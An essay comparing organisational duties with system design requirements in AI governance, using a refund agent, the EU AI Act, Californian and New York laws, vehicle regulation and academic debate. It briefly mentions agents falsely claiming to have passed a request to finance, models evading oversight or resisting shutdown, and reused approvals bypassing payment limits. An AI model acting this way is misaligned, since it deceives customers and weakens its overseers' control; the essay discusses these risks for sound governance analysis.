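# Whether AI governance should regulate organisations' procedures or the design of AI systems

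## Two places to put a rule about AI

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and internal rules that governments and organisations use to try to control what artificial intelligence does and settle who is responsible for it. These rules can apply to organisations or to AI systems themselves. An *organisational duty* obliges an organisation to do something, such as assess risks, write documentation or appoint people to oversee a system. A *system requirement* obliges the AI system to have some property, whoever runs it. For example, the system must stop on command or keep a record of its actions. Whether governance should move from duties towards requirements matters in practice because a company can comply with one kind of rule while breaking the other.

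### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and, if the complaint seems fair, pays a refund. The shop allows it to pay up to 200 euros. A regulator could control these payments with either of two rules. The *procedure rule* requires the shop to keep a written oversight procedure and review a sample of payments. The *limit rule* requires a system that cannot pay more than 200 euros without signed approval, records every payment and stops on command.

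An inspector can enforce the procedure rule without running the agent. The inspector first asks for the document, which should name the people who review payments and explain how they pick the sample and what they do when they find a bad payment. The inspector then looks for evidence that the reviews took place, such as dated reports and corrections, and may talk to a reviewer.

Under the limit rule, the inspector tries to break a test copy of the system and never needs to read the shop's written policies. She requests a refund of 201 euros with no approval, then with a forged approval, then with a genuine one that belongs to another customer. She compares the agent's log with the shop's bank statement to find any payments missing from the log. She gives the stop command halfway through a batch of refunds and checks whether any more money leaves.

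A genuine approval for one customer could be reused for another. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), which models its controls for AI agents on notaries and licensing bodies, requires evidence to be bound to one specific act, so that nobody can substitute an earlier approval for the current one. If a manager approves 350 euros for a broken lamp, the signature should cover only that sum, order and customer, and the payment software should reject it for anything else. Without this check, one careless approval could be reused to bypass the limit indefinitely.

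*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes "supervised" from "governed" execution. In supervised execution, a firm has policies, schedules reviews, collects logs and checks whether the output is acceptable. In governed execution, no action can happen without permission. The two refund rules fit this distinction closely but imperfectly, because the limit rule also requires a log, which doesn't prevent anything by itself.

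### How an agent acts

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and lists three parts of each one. The model, a large language model (a network trained on text), makes the decisions. Tools are outside functions that look up information or take actions, such as sending an email. Instructions set out how the agent should behave. Refunds are a common example. OpenAI's sample code gives an order-handling agent a function that starts a refund, and OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows.

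The model itself never touches the money. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, and other software runs the operation. That request is a *tool call*. For a refund the sequence goes like this:

1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each one takes.
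2. The model returns a tool call, which consists of the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount, say 180 euros.
3. The shop's software makes the payment and sends the result back to the model.
4. The model returns either another tool call, in which case the loop repeats, or a final reply to the customer.

A limit can be placed between steps 2 and 3. If the code that makes payments checks the amount against 200 euros and looks for a valid signature, the limit holds whatever a customer has talked the model into requesting. The shop could instead write "never refund more than 200 euros" into the model's instructions. The limit would then depend on *trained behaviour*, meaning what a model tends to do because of its training, and a sufficiently good story can overcome that tendency. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet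 and colleagues (2026) simulated a refund agent with a 500-dollar ceiling in the software. No refund above the ceiling went through, though they were testing their own firm's design.

A payment limit controls only payments. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but anything larger needs approval from the finance department, and no such approval exists. The customer demands far more. The agent fails if it promises the refund or claims to have passed the request to Finance. A payment limit would catch neither failure because no money moves, though the shop may still have to honour the promise.

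### Three kinds of regulation

Scholars of regulation named these options long before refund agents existed. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage at which they intervene in a firm's work: planning, acting or output.

*Management-based regulation* intervenes at the planning stage. It requires firms to study their own risks, plan how to control them and monitor the results, but lets the firms choose the measures. Under American food safety law, for example, a meat processor must identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point and state what it will do when a reading exceeds that limit.

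A *design standard*, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation, prescribes the equipment or the steps. A *performance standard* sets a result and leaves the means open, though how much freedom that gives depends on the wording. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) gives an example from the railways. A rule can require that plants beside the track not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, or that they stay at least three feet away. Both are performance standards, but the three-foot rule leaves much less room for dispute.

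For the refund agent, the three might read as follows.

| Kind of rule | What it would demand | What an inspector examines |
|---|---|---|
| Management-based regulation | The shop must work out how its agent could overpay, plan against this, and monitor and revise the plan | The plan, and records showing that staff follow it |
| Design standard | The payment software must contain a signature check that runs before it releases any sum above 200 euros | The code, and every route from the agent to the bank account |
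| Performance standard | No payment above 200 euros leaves without approval, and none leaves after a stop command | Test results and payment records |

The limit rule is mostly a performance standard, since the shop can choose how to make overpayment impossible. Its requirement to record every payment is closer to a design standard, because it specifies a feature the system must have. Such mixtures are normal. Coglianese and colleagues report that regulators treat design and performance standards as ends of a spectrum, and that some rules prescribe a design but let a firm depart from it if the firm can show that an alternative performs comparably.

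Management-based regulation binds the organisation because it regulates the firm's own planning. Performance and technology standards usually bind the product. Coglianese and Lazer point out that in fields like car safety, a performance standard requires the product to pass certain tests and a technology standard specifies features of its design. Compliance therefore depends on the car itself. But some prescriptive rules govern conduct, for instance by requiring a firm to inspect equipment at fixed intervals, and a performance standard can apply to a factory's emissions instead of anything the factory sells.

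The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) defines the regulated entity as the individual or organisation that has the legal obligation to comply. An AI refund agent cannot be fined, so a rule said to bind the system still places the legal duty on the company, and the inspector checks compliance by examining the product. The National Academies also warn that some professionals use "performance-based" for rules that require a management programme, so it is safer to look at what a rule requires than at what its supporters call it.

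### Model, system and system in use

The meaning of the requirement "the system must be governable" depends on what counts as part of the system. The *model* is the trained network alone. The *system* is the network together with its tools, software and limits. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes an agent similarly, as a model, tools and guardrails. The *system in use* adds the people and the work around it. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026), the source of this last term, argues that risk often arises from workflow, staff reliance, supervision and incentives, and that a framework aimed only at the model or tool can miss it.

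A model would be governable if its developers could find out why it produces the refund requests it does and could change that tendency. A stop command hardly makes sense at this level, because a model is a file of numbers until software runs it. The system is governable if the limit holds, the log is complete and the stop command works. The system in use is governable if somebody reads the log, can recognise a suspicious refund and has the authority to stop the agent, even outside working hours.

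A system can pass every test in the limit rule even though the shop has no limit in practice. This would happen if a clerk signed every approval request within two seconds of its arrival, because every payment above 200 euros would still have a valid signature.

The choice of level matters more for some applications than for others. Simons and Broniatowski compare two tools for consumer lending. One is a conventional model that scores loan risk, which a lender can govern largely through its scores, thresholds and validation. The other is a language-model assistant for staff who assess applications, where the risk may lie in how much they rely on its output and how they document their decisions. A rule about the model would fit the scoring tool fairly well but miss much of what could go wrong with the assistant.

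### Governability and safety

Simons and Broniatowski define *governability* as the degree to which a system in use "can be known, interpreted, acted on, and corrected". For the refund agent, knowing means having the log, and interpreting means being able to tell why a given customer got 180 euros. Acting on the agent includes stopping it, and correcting it might mean lowering the limit or rewriting its instructions.

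Their definition also makes the degree of governability depend on the boundary from which an organisation governs. If the shop rents its agent from a supplier, the shop can cut off payments but probably cannot retrain the model, while the supplier can retrain the model but may never see the shop's bank statement. Each can therefore govern the same agent in different respects, and a law that requires "governability" without saying for whom leaves unclear which respects it covers.

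Governability is also different from safety. A refund agent with no log and no stop command might go a whole year without making a wrong payment, but if it began making them, nobody could see it or intervene. A governable system can also be unsafe. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that a structure which reliably enforces a policy will enforce a bad policy just as reliably. If an engineer types 20,000 where the limit should be 200, the software will hold the agent to 20,000 every time.

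Some researchers have begun to measure the two separately. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for robots with seven dimensions, including whether a robot uses capabilities it has no permission to use, how quickly a human can override it and how complete an audit trail it leaves. If a robot completes its task by going through a restricted door, an ordinary benchmark counts that as a success, and a safety test might well pass it if nobody was hurt, but *EmbodiedGovBench* counts it as a governance failure.

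*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also separates the two questions. It argues that developers must build in the properties that make a system governable, such as the ability to observe it and to intervene, when they design it, because adding them after deployment is too late. If that is right, system requirements deserve serious attention, since no oversight procedure can supply a capability that the product lacks. The claim looks too strong for the refund agent, whose tool calls already pass through the shop's own software, where an engineer can add a limit or a log at any time. It is more plausible for an agent that works through a web browser logged in to the shop's bank, because each tool call is a click or a keystroke and no single one can be identified as a refund.

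### A strong and a weak form of the question

The strong form of the proposal would replace organisational duties with system requirements. Laurent Goujon, an engineer at IBM, comes close to this position in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), which describes an architecture that ensures every autonomous act is explicitly authorised, continuously audited and reversible. The book is conceptual and reports no measurements. It guarantees only that, under stated assumptions, every act the system admits carries a verified authorisation, not that the authorisation was wise. Goujon also still assigns roles and responsibilities to people.

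Doing so seems unavoidable. Somebody has to decide whether the refund limit is 200 euros or 2,000, who may sign approvals, and what happens to a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses. No property of the agent settles these questions. A defender of the strong form could leave them to the regulator, but the regulator would then be setting refund limits for every shop in the country.

The weak form keeps the duties on organisations, but holds that the law should require a property instead of a procedure meant to achieve it where engineers can build that property into a system and an outsider can test for it. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), want management-based regulation to be the main instrument for AI, with firms documenting their systems, identifying possible failures and submitting to audits. They also accept some targeted prescriptive rules, such as one requiring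 a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. They would rely on such rules less than the weak form does, because they think AI is too varied and changeable to be governed mainly by fixed requirements.

The dispute depends largely on two questions that evidence can address. The first is how many of the demands that regulators now place on organisations have a counterpart that engineers can build. The second is whether an outsider with no reason to trust the company can confirm that the system running today is the one that passed the test.

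## What current laws and standards demand of organisations and of systems

The table below sorts regulators' main demands by what they bind, as a first step in judging how many of them engineers could build into a product. It lists laws alongside voluntary standards, a vetoed bill and a company's draft, so the last column matters as much as the others.

These texts show what people have demanded, not what companies do. A law that requires a stop button, for example, does not show that any system has one. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of two of the best-known documents, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the American NIST framework. Both specify what compliant systems and processes should look like, but neither addresses whether institutions can verify compliance in practice.

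| Text | Main demand | What it binds | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it | Mostly the organisation | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 10 | Use suitable, representative data and examine them for bias | The organisation and its data | As Article 9 |
| Article 12 | Record events automatically | The system | As Article 9 |
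| Article 14 | Let people oversee, override and stop the system | The system, and the people who use it | As Article 9 |
| Article 15 | Reach appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system | As Article 9 |
| Article 17 | Keep a documented quality management system | The organisation | As Article 9 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Run a management system for AI | The organisation | Voluntary standard |
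| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Govern, map, measure and manage AI risks | The organisation | Voluntary guidance |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Write a safety framework, assess severe risks, report incidents | Mostly the organisation | Voluntary route to meeting legal duties |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | The organisation | Law since January 2026 |
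| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as SB 53 | The organisation | Law, applies from January 2027 |
| US Defense Department, "governable" principle (2020) | Detect unintended consequences, allow deactivation | The system | Internal policy |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) | Let a controller observe the system and intervene | The system | Voluntary specification |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Be able to shut down a model fully | The system and the computers that run it | Vetoed bill |
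| Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (2026) | Accept shutdown, fail a task rather than evade a rule | The model | Company draft |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (2020) | Pass an audit of the maker and tests of the vehicle | Both | Law in countries that apply it |
| Amodei's outline (2026) | Assess risks, admit outside testers, wait between models | Both | Proposal |

Of the legally binding texts covered here, only the AI Act and the UN vehicle regulation set requirements for the system itself, while the two American state laws impose duties on developers.

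### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed requirements on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) describes the Act as product legislation, like EU rules on machinery, medical devices and toys. Under Article 8, therefore, the system itself "shall comply" with the requirements, though the provider must ensure that it does.

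Article 12 of the EU AI Act contains the plainest system requirement. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, and an inspector can check this by running it. At the other extreme, Article 17 requires the provider to keep a quality management system, with written policies, procedures and instructions covering areas such as design control, testing, incident reporting and accountability.

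Article 9 imposes a procedural duty, a continuous risk management process, but it also favours design. A provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. Protective measures come next, for risks the provider cannot eliminate, and information and training for deployers come last. A warning in the manual is therefore a poor substitute for a limit the provider could have built into the system. The provider must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance.

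Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, among other things, to override an output and halt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. The safe state matters because an abrupt halt can itself do damage. For example, a refund agent that stops after paying a customer but before recording the payment may pay again when it restarts.

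Overseers must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Engineers can design an interface that encourages this awareness, but they cannot guarantee it. The article lets the provider leave some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, so it covers how the system is used as well as how it is designed.

The Act is much vaguer about how well a system must perform. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Governance-as-Code* that an engineer who wants to test for this has to choose a pass mark, because the Act supplies none. Article 10 similarly requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, but someone must first decide how to measure bias. Both articles regulate the product itself, but the provider sets much of the standard for passing. Article 15 is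 a loose performance standard, more like a rule that trackside plants must not be a fire hazard than a rule that they must be kept three feet away.

None of the six articles applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late.

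### What ISO/IEC 42001 lacked

Those standards are supposed to fill in what the Act leaves vague. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. If the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a system that complies with it gains a *presumption of conformity*. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not comply.

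One existing candidate was the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should establish and run a management system for AI. Companies can be certified against it. The Commission's analysts examined it together with ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, and found that the two standards focused on organisational matters, with "limited product orientation", and had gaps in their technical coverage of the Act's requirements.

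The two approaches also define risk differently. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission contrasts this with a definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an expected result. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI.

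An employer's screening software might wrongly reject applicants whose careers were interrupted by illness. If plenty of other good candidates remain, this hardly affects the employer's objectives, and an employer whose management system is built around those objectives could rate the risk as small. But the harm falls on the rejected applicants, whom the Act is meant to protect.

The Commission therefore requested a new quality management standard, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026 as EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 may be able to reuse some of their work, because the draft standard has an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, according to *prEN 18286* from ELOT, the Greek standards body.

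EN 18286 is a standard for organisations, since it supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act. In October 2026 it was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the European Parliament reported that the rest were still in development. So the EU has a finished standard for the part of the Act most like ISO/IEC 42001, but none for the requirements that apply to systems.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft on logging, gives some idea of what the other standards may contain. One clause requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle, and the next requires the provider to decide how much traceability the system needs for its purpose. If the system could cause irreversible harm, for instance, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it.

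In the draft, traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is close to verifying that the system running today is the one that passed the test. Because the provider's own software writes the logs, an outsider would need some reason to trust them before using them for this check.

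Other standards will probably mix demands in the same way. The JRC doubts that a standard can prescribe human oversight measures for every AI system, and expects standards to regulate how providers select, implement and test those measures, with verifiable outcomes. It takes a similar view of accuracy thresholds. This is reasonable for an Act that covers both recruitment software and critical infrastructure, but it means that detailed standards often turn a requirement on the system into a requirement on how the provider makes choices about it.

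### Turning the Act into tests

Paul and Nandy tried to turn the Act's requirements into software checks. They wrote 43 criteria that a computer can evaluate before or during a system's deployment, and tested them on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator. The software reproduced all the findings of a manual expert audit with roughly 75% less labour.

That suggests engineers can build technical counterparts to a good part of the Act, although the researchers were testing their own framework and used only two systems. Some of the checks also assess the system's behaviour only indirectly. For robustness, the software compares test results with a threshold, but the provider still declares and justifies that threshold. Outsiders can then see and dispute it, which is better than an auditor applying a threshold without disclosing it.

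Before selling a system, a provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the legal requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Paul and Nandy give the example of a chatbot whose team rebuilds its document index three weeks after the assessment. The rate of false answers rises from 4% to 9%, yet they argue that no reassessment follows, because the model itself has not changed.

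Their reading seems too narrow. The Act's definition, which CEN's logging draft repeats with small changes, covers a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects compliance. The change need not touch the model, so a jump to 9% could well count. The word "foreseen" creates a more serious loophole. A provider that listed routine index rebuilds in its first assessment could argue that no rebuild is a substantial modification, however badly one turns out. Paul and Nandy's software closes this loophole by comparing the current document collection with a fingerprint of the one that was assessed, and requiring a new evaluation if they differ.

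### Duties on developers

Rules for the developers of general-purpose models, which have many uses, rely more heavily on procedures. So does the *AI Risk Management Framework* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which applies to AI of every kind. It groups an organisation's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome under "manage" is that an organisation has mechanisms for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use, and staff understand their responsibilities for doing so. An auditor could look for the mechanism and the responsible person, but the framework sets no test that the system must pass, such as stopping within a set time.

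The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules for such models. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to writing a safety framework, identifying and analysing severe risks, deciding whether those risks are acceptable, and reporting serious incidents. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as an American meat processor sets its own limit at each control point. Following the code does not give developers a presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards can do that, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

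California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

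A developer can break SB 53 by departing from its own framework, so what the law requires depends a good deal on how specific each developer chooses to be. If a company wrote in its framework that its staff could halt any internal agent within a minute, it would have imposed something like a system requirement on itself. A company that wrote only that it "maintains appropriate shutdown procedures" would have a much weaker obligation.

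New York's RAISE Act, which is due to apply from January 2027, follows a similar plan but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the law close to SB 53, which contains no such prohibition.

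### Texts that bind the system

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, one of which is that AI should be "governable". *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) summarises this as a demand on design. A system must fulfil its intended function while being able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unwanted ways. This definition is narrower than Simons and Broniatowski's, which also includes being able to interpret and correct a system. The principle also sets no threshold for compliance, so a missile defence system and a logistics planner could both be "governable" while differing enormously in how quickly a human can stop them.

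ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, treats an AI system as controllable if a controller, which may be a person or another machine, can intervene in its functioning. The controller must be able to observe the system's state and change it. The specification also covers the handover of control, including the resources it takes and what happens if the system's state is uncertain during the handover. With the refund agent, a clerk who takes over a batch of refunds would be able to see which payments have already gone out. The specification includes ways to verify controllability, but compliance is voluntary.

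California came close to making a shutdown capability a legal requirement. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant halting the training and every copy or derivative of the model under the developer's control. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

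The words "under the developer's control" left a large gap, because they excluded copies that other people had downloaded to their own computers, which a developer cannot shut down. For models on the developer's own machines, an inspector could have tested the capability by ordering a shutdown drill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was to selecting models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use, not to the shutdown clause.

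Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for the model itself. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

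SB 1047 called for a shutdown switch that works whatever the model does, whereas Microsoft's draft describes a model trained not to resist such a switch. An inspector can test the switch by pressing it, but testing the trained behaviour would require putting the model in many situations where resisting would help it finish its task, and she could never try them all.

### How vehicle rules combine the two

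The UN's rules on automated driving require checks on both the company and the product. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Before a country approves such a car, assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management system and its analysis of what could go wrong. A technical service, which is an independent testing body, then tests the vehicle on a track and on the road, using test parameters it chooses itself.

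Some of the requirements on the vehicle are very precise. Suppose another car cuts in ahead at a lower speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters its lane, exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared. While the automated car slows to the other car's speed, the gap between them shrinks by $v^2/(2 \times 6)$ metres, and dividing that distance by *v* expresses it as a time to collision. If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres. With a larger gap, the car must not hit the other vehicle, provided that the other driver holds a steady speed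 and the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

Nobody has to argue about whether this performance is "appropriate". The formula works because regulators know what they want the car to avoid and can describe the situation by speed and distance. They have no comparable formula for a chatbot that gives credit advice. Even for cars, the tests cover only a small share of what happens on a motorway, so the regulation also requires the audit, although the audit could not establish that the brakes respond in time.

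The regulation also requires the car to store data on events such as the system's activation and its requests for the driver to take over. Under a companion rule on software updates, UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process, valid for up to three years, and must assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. The rule also provides for an identification number that links a car to the approved version of its software. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle through a standard port. The manufacturer must protect it against tampering because a false number would defeat the check.

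### Amodei's outline

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed several requirements for the leading AI developers. Two of them, mandatory risk assessments and evaluators working inside the companies, are organisational duties. Amodei also wants outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait also regulates conduct, because an inspector would check it in the developer's records rather than by examining the model.

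Whether outside testing would impose requirements on the system itself depends on what happens after a bad result. If a model that failed could not go into use, developers would have to build in whatever property the test measured, and the scheme would resemble vehicle approval. If a developer only had to give the testers access and publish their findings, it would be closer to SB 53. The power to block training raises a further difficulty because the government would have to judge a model before it exists, using the developer's plans and tests of earlier models.

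## The case for duties on the organisation

Several scholars think regulators are right to aim most of their demands at organisations. They point to the variety of AI's uses, how little information a model has about its situation, the difficulty of identifying dangerous models by measurement, and risks that arise inside a company before it sells anything. Such arguments can show without data that a design rule would fail in some cases, because one clear counterexample is enough. They can't show how often the rule would fail, or that a duty on the firm would work better, since firms can neglect their duties too.

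### Uses too varied for fixed rules

A regulator who prescribes a design or a test has to assume a fairly stable class of products whose problems have known causes. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI does not form such a class. Some tools have a single purpose, like detecting skin cancer, while a general-purpose model can draft letters and write code. Developers keep changing both kinds. When something goes wrong, the cause may lie in the data, the hardware, the training or some combination, and the developer usually knows more about it than the regulator does.

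One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which correlate with race. The ban could even backfire if it kept developers from finding and correcting the discrimination.

Under the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum prefer, a regulator must decide, at a minimum, when a firm needs a risk management system, what the system must include, and how people will oversee the AI and the firm.

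They suggest deciding when to regulate by asking whether a person doing the same job would face regulation, and what the worst outcome could be. If a film recommender fails, customers may cancel their subscriptions, but a self-driving pizza van may hit someone. The measures should match the danger and the firm's record. A developer whose methods are known to leak sensitive information might have to monitor its AI more often, or get the regulator to approve its plan.

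Duties on organisations have reduced harm in some other industries, but Coglianese and Crum concede that firms may "go through the motions" and write their plans only for show unless supervision continues. That supervision includes outside audits, and Coglianese and Crum add that nobody can audit an algorithm without information about its training or operation. For an AI agent, much of that information has to come from a log of its actions, so a duty to submit to audits works much better if the system is also required to keep that log.

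A supporter of system requirements can accept that AI's uses vary and still argue that the systems have features in common. A refund agent, a coding agent and an agent that books hospital appointments do very different work, but in each case the model can emit a tool call that other software carries out. A regulator could require all three to have software outside the model that checks each call against the agent's authority, records it, and makes no further calls after a stop command. An inspector could test much of this with little knowledge of shops or hospitals.

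This reply works better for the form of a rule than for its content. A limit of 200 euros may suit a shop, but it would be useless for a hospital. Whether an agent can stop safely also depends on its task. The refund agent can halt between two payments, whereas an agent halfway through moving a company's database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. A uniform rule would probably have to require that every agent have a limit and a safe way to stop, and leave the firm to choose and justify both, which is partly management-based regulation again. The reply is also of little use for a model that only scores job applicants, because the harm comes from the score and there is no action to block.

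Some of Coglianese and Crum's own cases support the argument better than others. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman crossing a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That may be right, but a regulator could also have required the car to brake for a dummy on a dark track. They accept this kind of rule for narrow tasks, and say that an AI-assisted brake should presumably pass the same test as any other brake. Their argument is much stronger for a chatbot, because nobody could list in advance everything that people will ask it.

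### What a model cannot see

A second argument concerns misuse. In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider a phishing email that might tell an employee a deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. Making the model refuse all phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write any emails.

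Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary biology. A propagandist can get a model to summarise news stories accurately, then add the misleading context herself. In each case the user withholds the facts that would reveal her purpose, so she needs no trick to defeat the model's training. They conclude that the main defences must sit outside the model. For phishing, these include email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also look for misuse afterwards, which is easier because hundreds of queries from one account reveal more than any single query.

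The essay is mainly about misuse, and its claim is weaker than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks that feed a model hidden instructions. Even within misuse they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them without needing further context.

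Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks blanket statements that rule out either option don't help anyone choose. Given the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mostly on how common such exceptions are, which a handful of examples can't settle.

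The choice between duties and requirements depends more on whether the argument also applies to whole systems. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to intend it to apply to them, since they write that safety depends on the context of the "AI model or AI system". But the phishing example relies on missing information, and a system often has information that its model lacks. For example, the refund agent's payment software has the sum, the order and the manager's signature, whatever the customer has told the model.

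One way to judge a proposed system requirement is by whether the component that enforces it can observe the facts the requirement depends on. The 200-euro limit passes this test. A requirement never to pay a dishonest customer fails it, because if someone claims 180 euros for a lamp that never broke, the agent may pay without exceeding its authority, and its records might not show that the claim was false.

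The argument mostly doesn't apply to stop commands and logs, since neither depends on guessing what a user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals even rely on logs. They want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This is an organisational duty, but a host could hardly carry it out if its system kept no record of queries.

### Whom a rule covers and what it demands

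In American debates, the case for focusing on the company often begins with the narrower question of how a law should identify the developers it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that coverage should depend on a fact about the developer rather than its models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI.

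Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. American law regulates many financial firms as firms, with rules that vary by size, because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the rules apply to each drug. They think the most advanced AI resembles banking, because its developers change it constantly and must keep watching for new attacks.

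A trigger is separate from a demand, however, and the two can combine in any way.

| Trigger | A demand on the organisation | A demand on the system |
|---|---|---|
| The developer spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI | It must vet its staff | Its agents must stop on command |
| The developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | It must write a safety plan | It must be able to shut the model down |

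The bottom row roughly describes California's vetoed SB 1047, which used one measurement to trigger both kinds of demand. A legislator could accept everything Ball and Ramakrishnan say about triggers and still choose the top right cell. They argue separately that the demands should often concern a developer's procedures and activities, but their paper leaves the specific requirements open.

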